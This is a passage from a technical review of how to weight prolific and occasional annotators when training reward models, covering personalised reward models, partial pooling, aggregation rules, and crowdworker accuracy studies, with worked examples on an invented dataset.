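One remedy is to estimate reliability only from questions with clear answers, such as whether a calculation is correct, so that a preference for terse answers can't lower anyone's score. The developer could use the resulting weights on factual comparisons and give people equal say on style. This works best when a comparison is only about facts or only about style, but many involve both. For example, a longer answer may also be more accurate. Using factual scores on every comparison would be harder to justify, since skill at arithmetic doesn't entitle someone to more say over tone. But a very low score on easy questions probably means the person wasn't reading, which would affect their other comparisons too.

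Self-consistency can cover matters of taste, but it measures how stable a person's choices are rather than how good they are. Someone who always clicks the left-hand answer will appear consistent unless the project swaps the answers' positions the second time. Someone who always picks the longer answer will appear consistent even then, and the project can't tell whether this is a shortcut or a sincere preference. People may also repeat a choice because they remember it.

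A careful annotator with a mild preference may also look careless. Suppose an occasional annotator has a 40% chance of choosing the detailed answer each time they see the same pair. They would repeat their choice on only 52% of repeated questions, since 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. A prolific annotator with an 80% chance would repeat 68% of choices. With δ set to zero, the formula gives attentiveness scores of 0.04 and 0.36. Weighting in proportion to these scores would count a prolific annotator's comparison nine times as much as an occasional annotator's. If the occasional annotator instead firmly prefers detail on 40% of prompts and terseness on the rest, they would repeat every choice and get a perfect score. The original comparisons look the same in both cases, so only the repeated questions can distinguish them.

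Self-consistency is therefore more useful for finding people who click at random than for ranking careful annotators. Repeats should include pairs on which most people have a clear preference, and the project should be cautious about penalising someone for changing their mind on a close call. Occasional annotators can't supply enough repeats for individual estimates, but two from each of 100 people would give 200 for the group, which could show whether occasional annotators are less attentive on average.

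Dividing by volume keeps prolific annotators from gaining influence through quantity, but it only changes which group sets the standard for agreement-based estimates. The other group's preferences still count as errors. If the developer applies inverse-volume weights before the first pass, the terse answer gets the higher reward. When its reward is one point higher, occasional annotators get a reliability of 0.4 and prolific annotators get −1.2. The algorithm then treats the 10 prolific annotators as adversaries and reverses their votes, which supply about 47% of the next push toward terseness.

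Keeping reliabilities at or above zero would stop the algorithm from reversing anyone's votes, but it would also give up some protection against real adversaries, whose reversed answers are informative once the model has identified them. Sincere dissenters would still lose their influence, because the model has only one set of rewards and can represent persistent disagreement only as unreliability. A developer who wants to keep the dissenters' preferences could screen out careless work with factual tests and repeated questions, then give the remaining annotators equal total weight or use a reward model that allows for different tastes.

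## Reward models that represent each annotator

A developer can avoid mistaking sincere dissent for error by giving each annotator their own rewards. In the invented dataset, leaving chance variation aside, prolific annotators would get a reward gap of 1.39 in favour of detail, and occasional annotators a gap of 0.41 in favour of terseness. The model would then predict that prolific annotators prefer the detailed response 80% of the time and occasional annotators 40%, instead of predicting 72% for everyone. Its average loss per comparison would fall from 0.593 to 0.535.

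Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) prove in *MiCRo* that when people belong to groups with different rewards, a single pooled Bradley-Terry model keeps some error however flexible its reward function is. More data would not remove this error, which grows as the groups' choices diverge.

Twenty comparisons from one person are too few to train a large reward model, so practical designs share most parameters across annotators and fit only a few for each person.

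### Shared features and personal weights

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, write annotator i's reward for an answer as a weighted sum:

r_i(answer) = w_i1 φ_1(answer) + … + w_id φ_d(answer).

The d features φ are the same for everybody, while the weights w belong to annotator i. Training works as follows:

1. Take a language model and replace its final layer with d outputs, one for each feature.
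2. Give every annotator a list of d weights, and fit the features and all the weights together, using each annotator's own rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula.
3. When a new person arrives, freeze the features and fit only that person's weights to a few of their comparisons.

Step 3 is ordinary logistic regression, which is quick and reliable. Step 2 needs an identifier for each annotator, which can be anonymous.

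Suppose one feature measures detail and another measures accuracy. Prolific annotators weight detail at 1.39 and occasional annotators weight it at −0.41, while both groups weight accuracy at 2. If the terse answer contains an error that puts it one unit behind on accuracy, prolific annotators choose the detailed answer 97% of the time and occasional annotators choose it 83% of the time. The model can represent both their agreement about facts and their disagreement about style, which a single reliability score per person cannot.

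Barreto and colleagues tested the design on about 61,000 comparisons with simulated raters, each of whom liked or disliked 13 properties of an answer, such as its length or its number of adverbs. Given ten comparisons from each of 500 simulated users left out of training, the model predicted about 70% of their choices. The team also trained an ordinary reward model without identifiers, and refitting its final layer to each new user did not improve its predictions. Developers therefore seem to need the identifiers while the model learns its features, not only when they adapt it to a new user.

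The simulated raters were an easy case, because their tastes were weighted sums of a few properties and they never made mistakes. A harder test used existing reward models, trained on human preferences, to stand in for groups of people. With 50 comparisons from each new "user", the personal model matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. But the test excluded all examples on which two or fewer of these reward models disagreed with the majority, so it concentrated on divisive choices.

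### More people or more comparisons each

Barreto and colleagues also calculate how far the loss on the training data can stray from the loss over the whole population. Suppose m raters, drawn at random from that population, supply n comparisons each. For any fixed model whose loss lies between 0 and 1, the difference is at most

(1 / 3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + B))]

with probability at least 1 − δ, where g = ln(2/δ). W is the average variance of the loss within one person's comparisons, and B is the variance of the average loss between people. More comparisons per rater shrink only the W term, so with a fixed number of raters the bound never reaches zero. More raters shrink everything.

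The table divides 10,000 comparisons in four ways, taking δ = 0.05, W = 0.04 and B = 0.01 for illustration:

| Raters | Comparisons each | Largest likely difference in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.273 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.043 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.006 |

By this measure, one comparison per person is the best use of a budget. But the bound only limits how misleading the training loss can be, and an accurate training loss can still be high. One comparison gives almost no information about a person's weights, so a developer who wants personal rewards needs several from each annotator.

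The formula also assumes that every annotator contributes the same number of labels. When they don't, the noise from differences between annotators depends on the effective number of annotators, which is only about 15.5 in the invented dataset.

Personal parameters also have drawbacks. Barreto and colleagues show that if everybody has the same preferences, a model that distinguishes between people gains nothing and may need more data to match one that doesn't. Too many features cause a similar problem, because the model can become a set of nearly independent reward models that learn little from one another.

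### Mixtures of preference types

A mixture model assumes a small number of preference types instead of a separate taste for each person. In MiCRo, the system that Shen and colleagues built, the probability that answer A beats answer B is

Σ_k π_k(prompt) σ(r_k(A) − r_k(B)),

where r_k is the reward function of type k and π_k is that type's share, which can vary with the prompt. MiCRo learns the types from ordinary comparisons without annotator identifiers. A second stage adjusts the shares to a particular user, with the help of a small number of comparisons that come with context, such as the user's instructions.

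Without annotator identifiers, the types can be hard to recover. The invented dataset has only one kind of choice, so a mixture of people who always choose detail (72%) and people who never do (28%) would fit it exactly as well as the true groups. Varied data helps because each type must fit many pairs with one set of rewards. In some of Shen and colleagues' training data, the disagreements came from scoring the same answers on different qualities, so those types corresponded more to criteria than to people.

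The shares are also proportions of comparisons rather than of annotators, so a taste held only by prolific annotators can look common. MiCRo's training penalises unequal shares to keep one type from dominating, which makes the shares even less suitable as estimates of how many people hold each taste.

A developer who has annotator identifiers can assign each annotator to a type, which suits people who annotate only occasionally. Suppose one type chooses the more detailed response 80% of the time and the other 40%. A record of 8 such choices in 20 comparisons is about 2,000 times as likely to come from an annotator of the second type as from one of the first. Twenty comparisons can therefore be enough to place a person in one of two known types, even though they give only a rough estimate of that person's own rate.

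Some mixtures do not represent people. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines four reward functions for judging robot movements, but the combination depends only on the movement, so two annotators who disagree about the same movement still share one reward for it.

### Inferring taste from examples

A model can also read a few of a person's comparisons along with each new request and infer their taste without changing any parameters. Training such a model requires comparisons grouped by person. In tests by Barreto and colleagues, two general language models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did no better than chance when given ten comparisons this way. Newer models may do better, and tastes in adverbs are perhaps unusually hard to guess.

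*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) proves that a simplified network of this kind keeps making errors about some people even with unlimited examples. The network averages a person's choices and multiplies the result by fixed numbers learned in training. If choosing detail counts as +1 and choosing terseness as −1, the averages in the invented dataset are 0.6 for prolific annotators and −0.2 for occasional ones. The correct reward gaps are 1.39 and −0.41. With a multiplier of 2.03, the network is right about the occasional annotators but predicts that the prolific ones choose detail 77% of the time instead of 80%. It would predict 88% for somebody who chose detail 99% of the time.

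Sun and colleagues conclude that comparisons alone are not enough, so they add response times, since people tend to choose faster when their preference is strong. But the proof covers only a network with a single simplified layer. Logistic regression on the same features could recover all these tastes from enough comparisons, so the error comes at least partly from the network's design.

### Partial pooling

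Estimates for occasional annotators are noisy in any of these designs. Someone who chooses detail 40% of the time has about a 13% chance of choosing it in more than half of 20 comparisons, and would then appear to prefer it. Partial pooling reduces such errors by blending a personal estimate with the population's:

blended estimate = n/(n + k) × personal estimate + k/(n + k) × population estimate.

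Here n is the number of comparisons the person has made, and k is the number at which the two parts count equally. The best k is the noise variance of one comparison divided by the variance of taste between people, which is the same ratio that sets the limit in variance-based weights. A value of 25 suits a choice between two answers when people's preferences vary by about 10 percentage points. With k = 25, a person's own estimate gets 44% of the weight after 20 comparisons and 97% after 800.

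The more annotators differ from one another, the fewer labels each must provide before the blend gives their own data heavy weight. Developers don't need to choose k by hand, because they can estimate both variances from the data, which statisticians call empirical Bayes shrinkage.

### A test on PRISM

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, a single-author workshop paper, applies partial pooling to PRISM, whose participants scored answers from 0 to 100 as well as choosing between them. Raj first trained one shared reward model on 26,876 pooled comparisons. The method then fits a straight line for each rater j:

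score = α_j × reward + β_j.

The offset β_j measures how generous a rater is overall, and the slope α_j measures how much their scores move when the reward changes. The method pulls each slope and offset towards the population's value, more strongly for raters with less data. Raj's variance estimates imply a k of about 5 for the offset, so for a rater with six ratings, their own offset gets slightly more than half the weight.

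The test covered 1,394 raters with at least six ratings each. Raj predicted ratings that had not been used to fit the personal lines, and measured the typical error (root mean squared error) in points on the 100-point scale. The error was 25.52 with one line for everybody, 23.73 with separate personal lines, and 23.33 with partial pooling, which is 8.58% below the single line. Most of the improvement came from using personal lines, and partial pooling contributed the last 0.4 points.

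In stricter tests, the advantage shrank to 7.55% when Raj predicted each person's later ratings from earlier ones, and to 5.88% when Raj held out whole conversations. Predictions also got worse for 28.1% of raters. Partial pooling assumes that people with few ratings are fairly typical, which lowers the average error but makes predictions worse for those who are not.

The share of pairs that the model ranked correctly stayed at exactly 0.6834, because a line with a positive slope always gives the higher score to the answer with the higher reward. If two answers have rewards of 1 and 2, a rater with a slope of 10 and an offset of 40 would score them 50 and 60, while a rater with a slope of 4 and an offset of 70 would score them 74 and 78. The model predicts the same winner for both raters. One of the 1,394 raters had a slightly negative slope, but this didn't affect the measured accuracy.

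PEBS therefore models how people use a rating scale more than what they like. If the shared model favours detail, no positive slope can make it predict that an occasional annotator usually prefers brevity. A negative slope could, but it would also reverse the model's predictions of that person's preferences about accuracy and everything else.

Most of the gain came from adjusting offsets, which doesn't affect comparisons because an offset shifts both answers' scores equally and cancels when the same person compares them. Adjusting offsets alone reduced the error by 7.46%, and this reduction appeared even when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores. Slopes do affect how confident the predictions are. The average log loss on held-out pairs, which penalises misplaced confidence, improved by 5.7%, but that gain came from a minority of cases and the median change was close to zero.

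Raj also describes relabelling comparisons with the corrected rewards and training new assistants on them, which raised accuracy on held-out users by 8.81 percentage points for one model and 12.90 for another. But the correction almost never changes which answer ranks higher for a given rater, so the uncorrected reward model should have given nearly the same labels. The improvement may come from relabelling itself rather than from treating raters differently.

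Results varied on other datasets. The error fell by 9.66% on harm ratings from 100 people but by only 1.21% on OpenAssistant data, where one of two significance tests found no clear effect. A different procedure reduced the error on the OpenAssistant data by 8.33%, but Raj says this figure is not comparable. The OpenAssistant data was grouped by author rather than by rater, so neither figure shows how much personal calibration would help with its prolific rankers.

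### What prolific annotators still influence

Personal parameters reduce the need to discard data. If one prolific annotator always prefers bullet points, the model can store that preference in the annotator's own weights, where it affects nobody else's predictions. Unlike a cap with random selection, the personal model keeps all of that annotator's comparisons and still uses them to learn features everybody cares about, such as accuracy.

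But prolific annotators still have the most influence over the shared features, because Barreto and colleagues count every comparison equally when they fit them. In the invented dataset, 80% of those comparisons would come from ten people. If the model has only a few features, it may never learn a distinction that matters mainly to occasional annotators, such as whether an answer avoids jargon. Fitting their personal weights afterwards can't add the missing distinction.

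PEBS has the same weakness in two places. Raj trained the shared reward model on pooled comparisons, and the method calculates the population slope by weighting each rater's slope by its precision, which grows with the number of ratings. Raters with many ratings therefore influence the average most, and the slopes of raters with few ratings move furthest towards it.

The effect can be large. The table applies partial pooling with k = 25 to the invented dataset, using three different population averages:

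| How the population average weights people | Population average | Occasional annotator, true rate 40% | Prolific annotator, true rate 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| By volume | 72% | 58% | 80% |
| By precision, allowing for differences in taste | 47% | 44% | 79% |
| Equally | 44% | 42% | 79% |

The model's estimates for prolific annotators barely change whichever average the developer uses. But with the volume-weighted average, the model predicts that occasional annotators usually prefer detail, when they usually prefer terseness. Each of them would need to make more than 55 comparisons before the blended estimate of their preference for detail fell below 50%.

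A developer can correct this with inverse-volume weighting, which gives every annotator equal influence over the features. This weighting doesn't change which personal weights fit best for a given set of features, because those depend only on the annotator's own comparisons. If the loss also includes a penalty that pulls personal weights towards an average, the developer should rescale the penalty too. Otherwise it will pull an annotator with 800 comparisons towards the average as strongly as one with 20.

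### One assistant for everyone

If an assistant can adapt to its user, nobody has to choose whose taste it should follow. Suppose a person's satisfaction is the probability that they would prefer the answer they get to the other one. Giving prolific annotators detailed answers and occasional annotators terse ones yields 80% satisfaction for the first group and 60% for the second, an average of 62% across the 110 people. Giving everyone the terse answer, the best single choice, averages 56%.

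Many developers still release one assistant with the same behaviour for everybody, and then they have to combine the personal rewards. Liu and colleagues list several possible targets in their survey, including an average, a subgroup's preferences and a robust compromise. Each implies different weights:

| Rule | How often the assistant gives detail | Satisfaction of prolific annotators | Satisfaction of occasional annotators |
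|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average over comparisons | Always | 80% | 40% |
| Highest average over people | Never | 20% | 60% |
| Best for the worst-off group, one fixed answer | Always | 80% | 40% |
| Best for the worst-off group, mixing allowed | Half the time | 50% | 50% |

The first two rows are again a choice between weighting comparisons and weighting people. With a personal model for each annotator, a developer can make that choice after training and change it later without collecting new data or refitting any annotator's rewards.

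Protecting the worst-off group, a rule that Sun and colleagues trace to a 2024 method by Chakraborty and colleagues, ignores how much data each group supplied and how many people it contains. If everyone must get the same answer, the rule selects the detailed one, because that leaves occasional annotators at 40%, while the terse one would leave prolific annotators at 20%. The rule is meant to protect minorities, but here it favors the ten people who already supplied most of the data.

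If the assistant may vary its answers, the rule uses each style half the time, even if only one of the 110 people prefers detail, because any other split would give someone their preferred style less than half the time. Treating each person as a separate group would therefore let a single noisy estimate determine the result, so developers who use this rule need groups large enough to measure well. How they assign people to groups can also affect the result as much as any weight.

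*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes a jury instead. The assistant generates several candidate answers, each juror's personal reward model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Ballots record only the order of the answers, so a juror with strong preferences counts no more than one with mild preferences. How the jurors are selected matters more. A jury of 30 drawn at random from the people in the invented dataset would have about three prolific annotators, but one formed by drawing comparisons at random and seating whoever labelled them would have about 24.

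Freedman tried this with simulated jurors whose moral values she set by hand to resemble those of the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Each juror's model, fitted to 20 comparisons, put 86% to 91% of answer pairs in the right order. Four voting rules usually produced the same winner in seven of nine cases when all the jurors came from one century, but agreed on only one of three questions when the jury mixed all three centuries.

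On gender equality, for example, two rules that depend on first-place votes usually chose the answer that 16th-century juries favoured, while the Borda count and the Copeland rule usually chose the one that 20th-century juries favoured. The experiment shows that the voting rule can change the outcome, but it used only three questions and invented values, so it doesn't show how often this would happen with real annotators.

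### New users

When someone has made no comparisons, n = 0 in the partial-pooling formula, so the personal part gets no weight and the model predicts the population average. In the invented dataset, the predicted preference for detail is then 72% if annotators are weighted by how many comparisons they made, and 44% if they are weighted equally. Most people who use a public assistant have probably never compared answers for its developer, so the predictions for them depend on how the shared part weights annotators.

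A short questionnaire can help, as Barreto and colleagues got useful predictions from 10 to 30 comparisons per new user. With PEBS, personal fits did better than the population's line from five ratings onwards but worse at around three. Raj therefore recommends using the population's line until someone has given five ratings. Without partial pooling, personal lines needed 20 ratings just to match the population's line.

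A poor starting estimate takes longer to correct. With k = 25 and a volume-weighted average, the estimate for a new user who chooses detail 40% of the time would still be about 63% after 10 comparisons and 55% after 30. The choice of questions also matters. Freedman suggests asking new jurors about topics on which people are likely to differ, because comparisons that everybody answers the same way reveal little about any one person.

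Developers can also start from zero instead of the population average. Freedman fits each new juror's weights with a penalty that pulls them towards zero, so without any comparisons from that juror, the model would score all answers equally. This keeps prolific annotators' tastes out of the starting point, but it discards what nearly everyone agrees on, such as a preference for correct answers. Developers could combine the two by starting from the population's weights on features where people agree and from zero where they differ.

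Liu and colleagues also describe reward models that calculate a person's weights from background information, without any comparisons from that person. The PRISM data offer little support for this approach. Raj checked whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation or English fluency explained the raters' slopes and offsets. Only gender had a detectable effect, on the offset, and it accounted for less than 2% of the variation. That result concerns how people use the scale, so demographic traits could still predict which answers they prefer.

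## Are prolific annotators more accurate?

Volume could predict accuracy because practice makes people better, because careful people stay longer, or because the project gives more work to people who pass its checks. Each explanation would produce the same correlation, but they have different consequences for weighting. If practice is the cause, a prolific annotator's first 20 comparisons are no better than an occasional annotator's, and only the later ones deserve extra trust. If careful people stay longer, their comparisons were better from the start. If the project gave more work to people who passed its checks, volume reflects whatever those checks measured, which may have little to do with comparing answers. Anthropic's team, for instance, selected prolific crowdworkers mainly for sophisticated and varied conversations.

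Most of the evidence comes from tasks with right answers, such as finding objects in photographs.

### Volunteers who search for gravitational lenses

In the Space Warps project, volunteers search images of the sky for gravitational lenses, galaxies whose gravity bends the light of something behind them. According to *Space Warps* (2015), volunteers' skill on training images, where the organisers knew the answer, correlates strongly with the number of images they classified. The project measured each volunteer's contribution by adding up their skill over the images they classified, and about 1% of the volunteers made about 90% of the total contribution.

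The 90% figure combines skill with quantity, so it would be high even if everybody were equally skilled, as long as a few people did most of the work. The correlation is more relevant, but it doesn't show whether volunteers improved or the better ones stayed. The range of skill was so wide that a few thousand volunteers could have made comparable contributions if they had classified more images. Many capable people evidently stopped early, and trusting only prolific volunteers would have missed them.

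The way a project estimates skill can create part of such a correlation. If the software starts every newcomer's skill estimate at zero and raises it as evidence accumulates, people who leave early will look unskilled whether or not they were.

Practice may also help these volunteers more than it helps preference annotators. *Survey of Gravitationally-lensed Objects in HSC Imaging (SuGOHI). VI* (2020) describes a later search in which the organisers added training images to the ones volunteers graded. Some showed known or simulated lenses, and others had no lens. The organisers used them to sharpen volunteers' skills, so people who classified more images also got more training. Someone who compares chatbot answers for months may never learn which of their choices overlooked an error.

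*Setting up crowd science projects*, a review of research on volunteer science, describes an analysis of seven projects in which the top contributors tended to work more efficiently. The researchers took this as a sign of learning rather than inherent skill. But people can become more efficient by finishing more tasks per hour, without becoming more accurate.

### Paid workers over several months

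Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, followed workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk through three large image-labelling projects that lasted three to nine months. The busiest 20% of workers did about 90% of the work. The researchers measured accuracy at the start and end of each person's time on the task, for everyone who completed at least 100 tasks:

| Task | Workers | Accuracy at start | Accuracy at end |
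|---|---|---|---|
| Describing parts of an image | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers about an image | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking those questions and answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Practice made people faster but not more accurate. The average time for one check fell from 4.5 seconds to under 3.4. This is fairly strong evidence that long experience doesn't improve accuracy on simple factual tasks, although a harder task may leave more room to learn. The analysis doesn't show whether prolific workers are better than occasional ones, because it excluded everyone with fewer than 100 tasks.

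Hata and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,134 workers to find out why quality was so stable. Each task had 58 yes-or-no questions about whether a description matched part of an image, and three of them had known answers. Workers were randomly assigned to a strict or a lenient standard. They risked rejection if they got less than 96% of their last 30 known-answer questions right under the strict standard, or less than 70% under the lenient one. Only some workers could see their rating.

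Average accuracy was between 93.3% and 95.2% in all four versions, with no statistically significant effect of the standard or its visibility. But the standard affected who stayed. When workers could see the 96% limit, 200 of 267 stopped after falling below it. Almost everyone who could see the 70% limit continued even if they fell below it. In a project with a strict, visible standard, prolific workers may therefore be more accurate because less accurate workers left, even if nobody improved.

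A worker's average accuracy on their first five question-writing tasks also predicted their accuracy in the last tenth of their work. The typical error was 3.4 percentage points, compared with 6.9 for a guess based on the average worker. A developer could therefore measure accuracy without waiting to see who becomes prolific. However, those five tasks contained 70 questions and answers, while an occasional annotator in the invented dataset makes only 20 comparisons. The researchers also tested the prediction only on people who completed at least 200 tasks.

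These results probably extend to the parts of preference work that involve checking something, such as whether code runs or a date is correct. They don't show that an annotator has better judgement about tone or answer length.

### What MultiPref can and cannot show

MultiPref is more relevant to the question because it consists of preference judgements and records who made each one. Its 227 annotators averaged about 184 judgements each. According to *ResponseRank*, each pair was judged by two crowdworkers and two experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field.

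MultiPref assumes that annotators within each group do not vary. *Whose Gold?* shows that this is wrong, since the two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of pairs. Some of these disagreements may be between a preference and a tie, but they still show that people with graduate degrees don't all judge alike.

Experts and crowdworkers also differed as groups. *Whose Gold?* looked at the 2,885 pairs on which each group was unanimous and found that the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of them. These pairs are probably easier than most, so the paper treats 9.2% as a minimum.

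Experts may have noticed errors that crowdworkers missed, or wanted a different kind of answer. If the two groups disagreed mostly because of mistakes on close calls, they should disagree less often when one answer came from a much better model. But they disagreed on 48% of pairs from closely matched models and 51% of pairs from models far apart in quality. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, since a better model doesn't always give the better answer.

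None of these results concerns how many pairs each annotator judged. An expert could have judged a few and a crowdworker hundreds, or the reverse. The time records don't show whether prolific annotators are more accurate, either. *ResponseRank* found that time was a poor guide to preference strength in MultiPref, perhaps because annotators also had to rate separate qualities and justify their choices. A short time could reflect a clear preference, a brief justification or little care.

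Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimated a reliability for each of the 227 annotators while training an assistant on their choices. Suppose the assistant's current preferences give a probability p that the chosen answer is really the better one, and the annotator's current reliability is η. The method's confidence in that comparison is then

pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)).

If an annotator's reliability, η, is 0.9 and they pick an answer that the assistant gives only a 10% chance, the confidence in that comparison is 50%. An annotator's reliability moves towards the average confidence in their comparisons. Most annotators ended up with high reliabilities, but some had much lower ones, for all four starting values the researchers used.

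Cao and colleagues don't report how these estimates vary with volume, and simply plotting one against the other could mislead. In their main experiments, every annotator's estimate starts at 0.9, and each training batch that includes the annotator moves it a tenth of the way towards the latest average confidence in their comparisons. If that average stayed at 0.6, the estimate would be 0.78 after five updates and 0.60 after fifty. An occasional annotator would therefore look more reliable than an equally unreliable prolific one, just because the method had updated their estimate less often.

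### Fatigue, shortcuts and automated entries

Fatigue could make prolific annotators less accurate. Hata and colleagues cite United States Air Force research in which airmen's thinking and physical condition worsened during long compulsory shifts. Crowdworkers can usually stop when they are tired, which may explain why their accuracy did not decline over months. Those long-term averages could still hide a decline towards the end of a long day.

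Accuracy can also stay high while effort falls. In the image-description project, workers' phrasing became slightly more repetitive over time, and about 7% of workers came to write much the same sentences for almost every image. These descriptions could be factually correct, so an accuracy test would not have caught them. A preference annotator could similarly start picking the longer answer without reading either one. This would save time and often give a plausible result, so the annotator could do a lot of work before anybody noticed.

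Rewards for quantity make such habits more tempting. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues argue that annotators will save effort by choosing at random if nobody monitors them. In a more reassuring experiment by Hata and colleagues, workers who could see that they needed only 70% still averaged 93.6%. But those workers had approval ratings of at least 95% from earlier jobs, which gave them a reputation to protect, and they knew the researchers were checking their work. A volunteer who earns leaderboard points may have less reason to be careful.

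When annotators automate their entries, volume no longer indicates care. A script can easily make hundreds of random choices, so a very high volume may be a reason for suspicion. OpenAssistant's organisers didn't say how many of their users may have automated their entries.

### Why agreement is a poor measure of accuracy

The easiest way to compare prolific and occasional annotators, counting how often each group agrees with the consensus, favours whichever group supplied most of that consensus. Agreement-based weights have the same flaw. In the invented dataset, prolific annotators are 80% accurate and occasional ones 40% if the pooled comparisons decide the right answer. If each person has one equal vote, the same choices make prolific annotators 20% accurate and occasional ones 60%.

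Hata and colleagues also relied on majority votes in their long-term data, and a small share of workers cast most of those votes. But when they compared 1,000 of the majority decisions with their own judgement, 98.2% matched. When new workers voted on 15,000 items six months later, 99.3% of the majority decisions were the same. A consensus can therefore be a good measure when the question has a right answer that most people can see. On questions of taste, a second vote by the same kind of people would only reproduce their preferences.

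Using an AI judge doesn't solve the problem. *Whose Gold?* tested three open models as judges of MultiPref pairs, and all three agreed more often with the crowdworkers' majority than with the experts', by about 4 to 7 percentage points. Cao and colleagues' training method has a similar problem because it scores annotators against the assistant's own preferences, which come partly from those annotators. With one base model, the method raised the assistant's win rate on a standard benchmark from 36.7% to 41.1%, but an AI judge decided the winners, so the improvement doesn't prove that the annotators with low reliability scores were careless.

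### A test by volume group

No published study of preference data appears to have compared the accuracy of prolific and occasional annotators without relying on agreement. A project could do so by hiding comparisons with known answers and repeats of earlier comparisons in its normal work.

Known answers should come from evidence outside the votes, such as running the code or checking a calculation. The correct answer should be the longer one in half the items and the shorter one in the rest, so that an annotator who likes detailed answers can't get a high score without noticing any errors. Repeated items would show whether people make stable choices on matters of taste, as in the self-consistency checks described earlier. The gap before a repeat should be the same for both groups. Otherwise, a prolific annotator could see the repeat hundreds of comparisons later, while an occasional annotator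 with 20 comparisons will see it soon after the original and may remember it.

Everybody should get some hidden items in their first 20 comparisons, because the project won't yet know who will become prolific. Prolific annotators should then get more of them at regular intervals. The pattern of results would help to distinguish the explanations:

| Explanation | Future prolific annotators' first 20 comparisons | Their later comparisons |
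|---|---|---|
| Practice improves people | No better than other people's | Better than their first |
| Careful people stay longer | Better than other people's | About the same as their first |
| The project removes people who fail checks | Better than other people's | About the same as their first |
| Fatigue or shortcuts | No better than other people's | Worse than their first |

To tell whether prolific annotators are more accurate because careful people stay longer or because the project's own checks remove people who fail, the project would have to let people continue during the test even if they failed. It should also draw the hidden items at random from the same pool for everyone, so that one group doesn't get easier items.

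Comparing groups of annotators makes the test possible even when most people do very little. In the BashTheBug project, volunteers read photographs of laboratory tests on tuberculosis drugs. *A crowd of BashTheBug volunteers* reports that almost half of the 9,372 volunteers made ten or fewer classifications, while the ten most active made about 13% of the total. A project can't estimate one person's accuracy from a single classification, but it can combine the results from thousands of people who did so little. To group people correctly, however, it needs accounts that persist between visits. BashTheBug counted unregistered volunteers again each time they returned, so some experienced people may have looked like newcomers.

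The number of hidden known-answer items needed depends on the size of the accuracy difference. If prolific annotators are right 85% of the time and occasional ones 70%, 200 items per group would show the difference clearly. Distinguishing 80% from 75% would take about 1,100 items per group, or roughly 550 occasional annotators judging two each. These figures treat every answer as independent. If accuracy varies among prolific annotators with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, the average for a group of ten has a standard error of about 3 points, however many items they judge.

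That uncertainty matters to someone who wants a general rule about prolific annotators, but a developer who only needs to decide how far to trust ten particular people can test each of them. If 40 of an annotator's 800 comparisons are hidden items with known answers, the standard error for someone who is right 85% of the time would be about 6 percentage points. That is precise enough to recognise random clicking but not to rank careful annotators. The hidden items would not catch a script that sends every pair to a capable language model, since it could pass both kinds of check.

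## Do prolific annotators prefer different things, and does it change the model?

Caps and inverse-volume weights correct a bias only if prolific and occasional annotators prefer different answers on average. There is little published evidence on whether they do, and some of it concerns the make-up of the whole pool of contributors, which is a different problem.

### A skewed pool and a skew within the pool

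OpenAssistant's organisers announced a survey on the project's Discord channel and received 270 answers. Köpf and colleagues report that 89.1% of the annotators identified as male and that the median age was 26, so the project probably had too few women and older people. But these figures don't show whether the busiest volunteers preferred different answers from the rest, which is the only difference that reweighting by volume can correct.

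Suppose men choose the detailed answer 70% of the time and women 40%, and the developer wants to serve a public that is half female, with an average preference of 55%. The table uses the volumes from the invented dataset:

| Men among prolific annotators | Men among occasional annotators | Detailed answer, every comparison equal | Detailed answer, every person equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89% | 89% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
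| 95% | 75% | 67.3% | 63.0% |

When both groups have the same share of men, weighting by volume does not change the result in any form. When the prolific group has more men, inverse-volume weighting removes about a third of the error. To remove the rest, the developer would have to recruit more women or give women's comparisons more weight.

The survey also describes the busiest volunteers better than it describes volunteers as a whole. Its 270 respondents were about 2% of the volunteers, and Köpf and colleagues expected active contributors to be more likely to answer. If people who did only a few tasks were a more mixed group, OpenAssistant would resemble the second row of the table, but we can't tell from the survey whether they were.

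Prolific and occasional annotators can also differ in taste even when their demographics match. Someone who ranks replies every evening may like long technical answers more than a casual visitor of the same age and sex does. A developer therefore learns more by comparing the two groups' choices than by comparing their ages.

### Evidence from annotators who wrote the data

The best evidence that models learn the habits of particular annotators predates today's assistants and comes from another kind of data. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied three datasets that crowdworkers wrote: OpenBookQA, which has science questions; CommonsenseQA, which has questions about everyday knowledge; and MNLI, in which a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

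| | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 5,457 | 11,096 | 402,517 |
| Annotators | 84 | 132 | 380 |
| Share written by the busiest annotator | 24% | 17.1% | 9.6% |
| Accuracy without annotator identifiers | 52.2% | 53.6% | 82.9% |
| Accuracy with annotator identifiers | 56.4% | 55.3% | 84.5% |
| Change in accuracy on unseen occasional annotators, in points | −23.3 to −12.4 | −9.5 to +6.5 | −4.6 to +2.5 |

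The researchers trained BERT, an older language model, with and without a label that identified each example's writer. Adding the label raised accuracy on all three datasets, although the gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance (p = 0.12). The gain on MNLI was only 1.6 points, but it was statistically significant because the dataset is so large.

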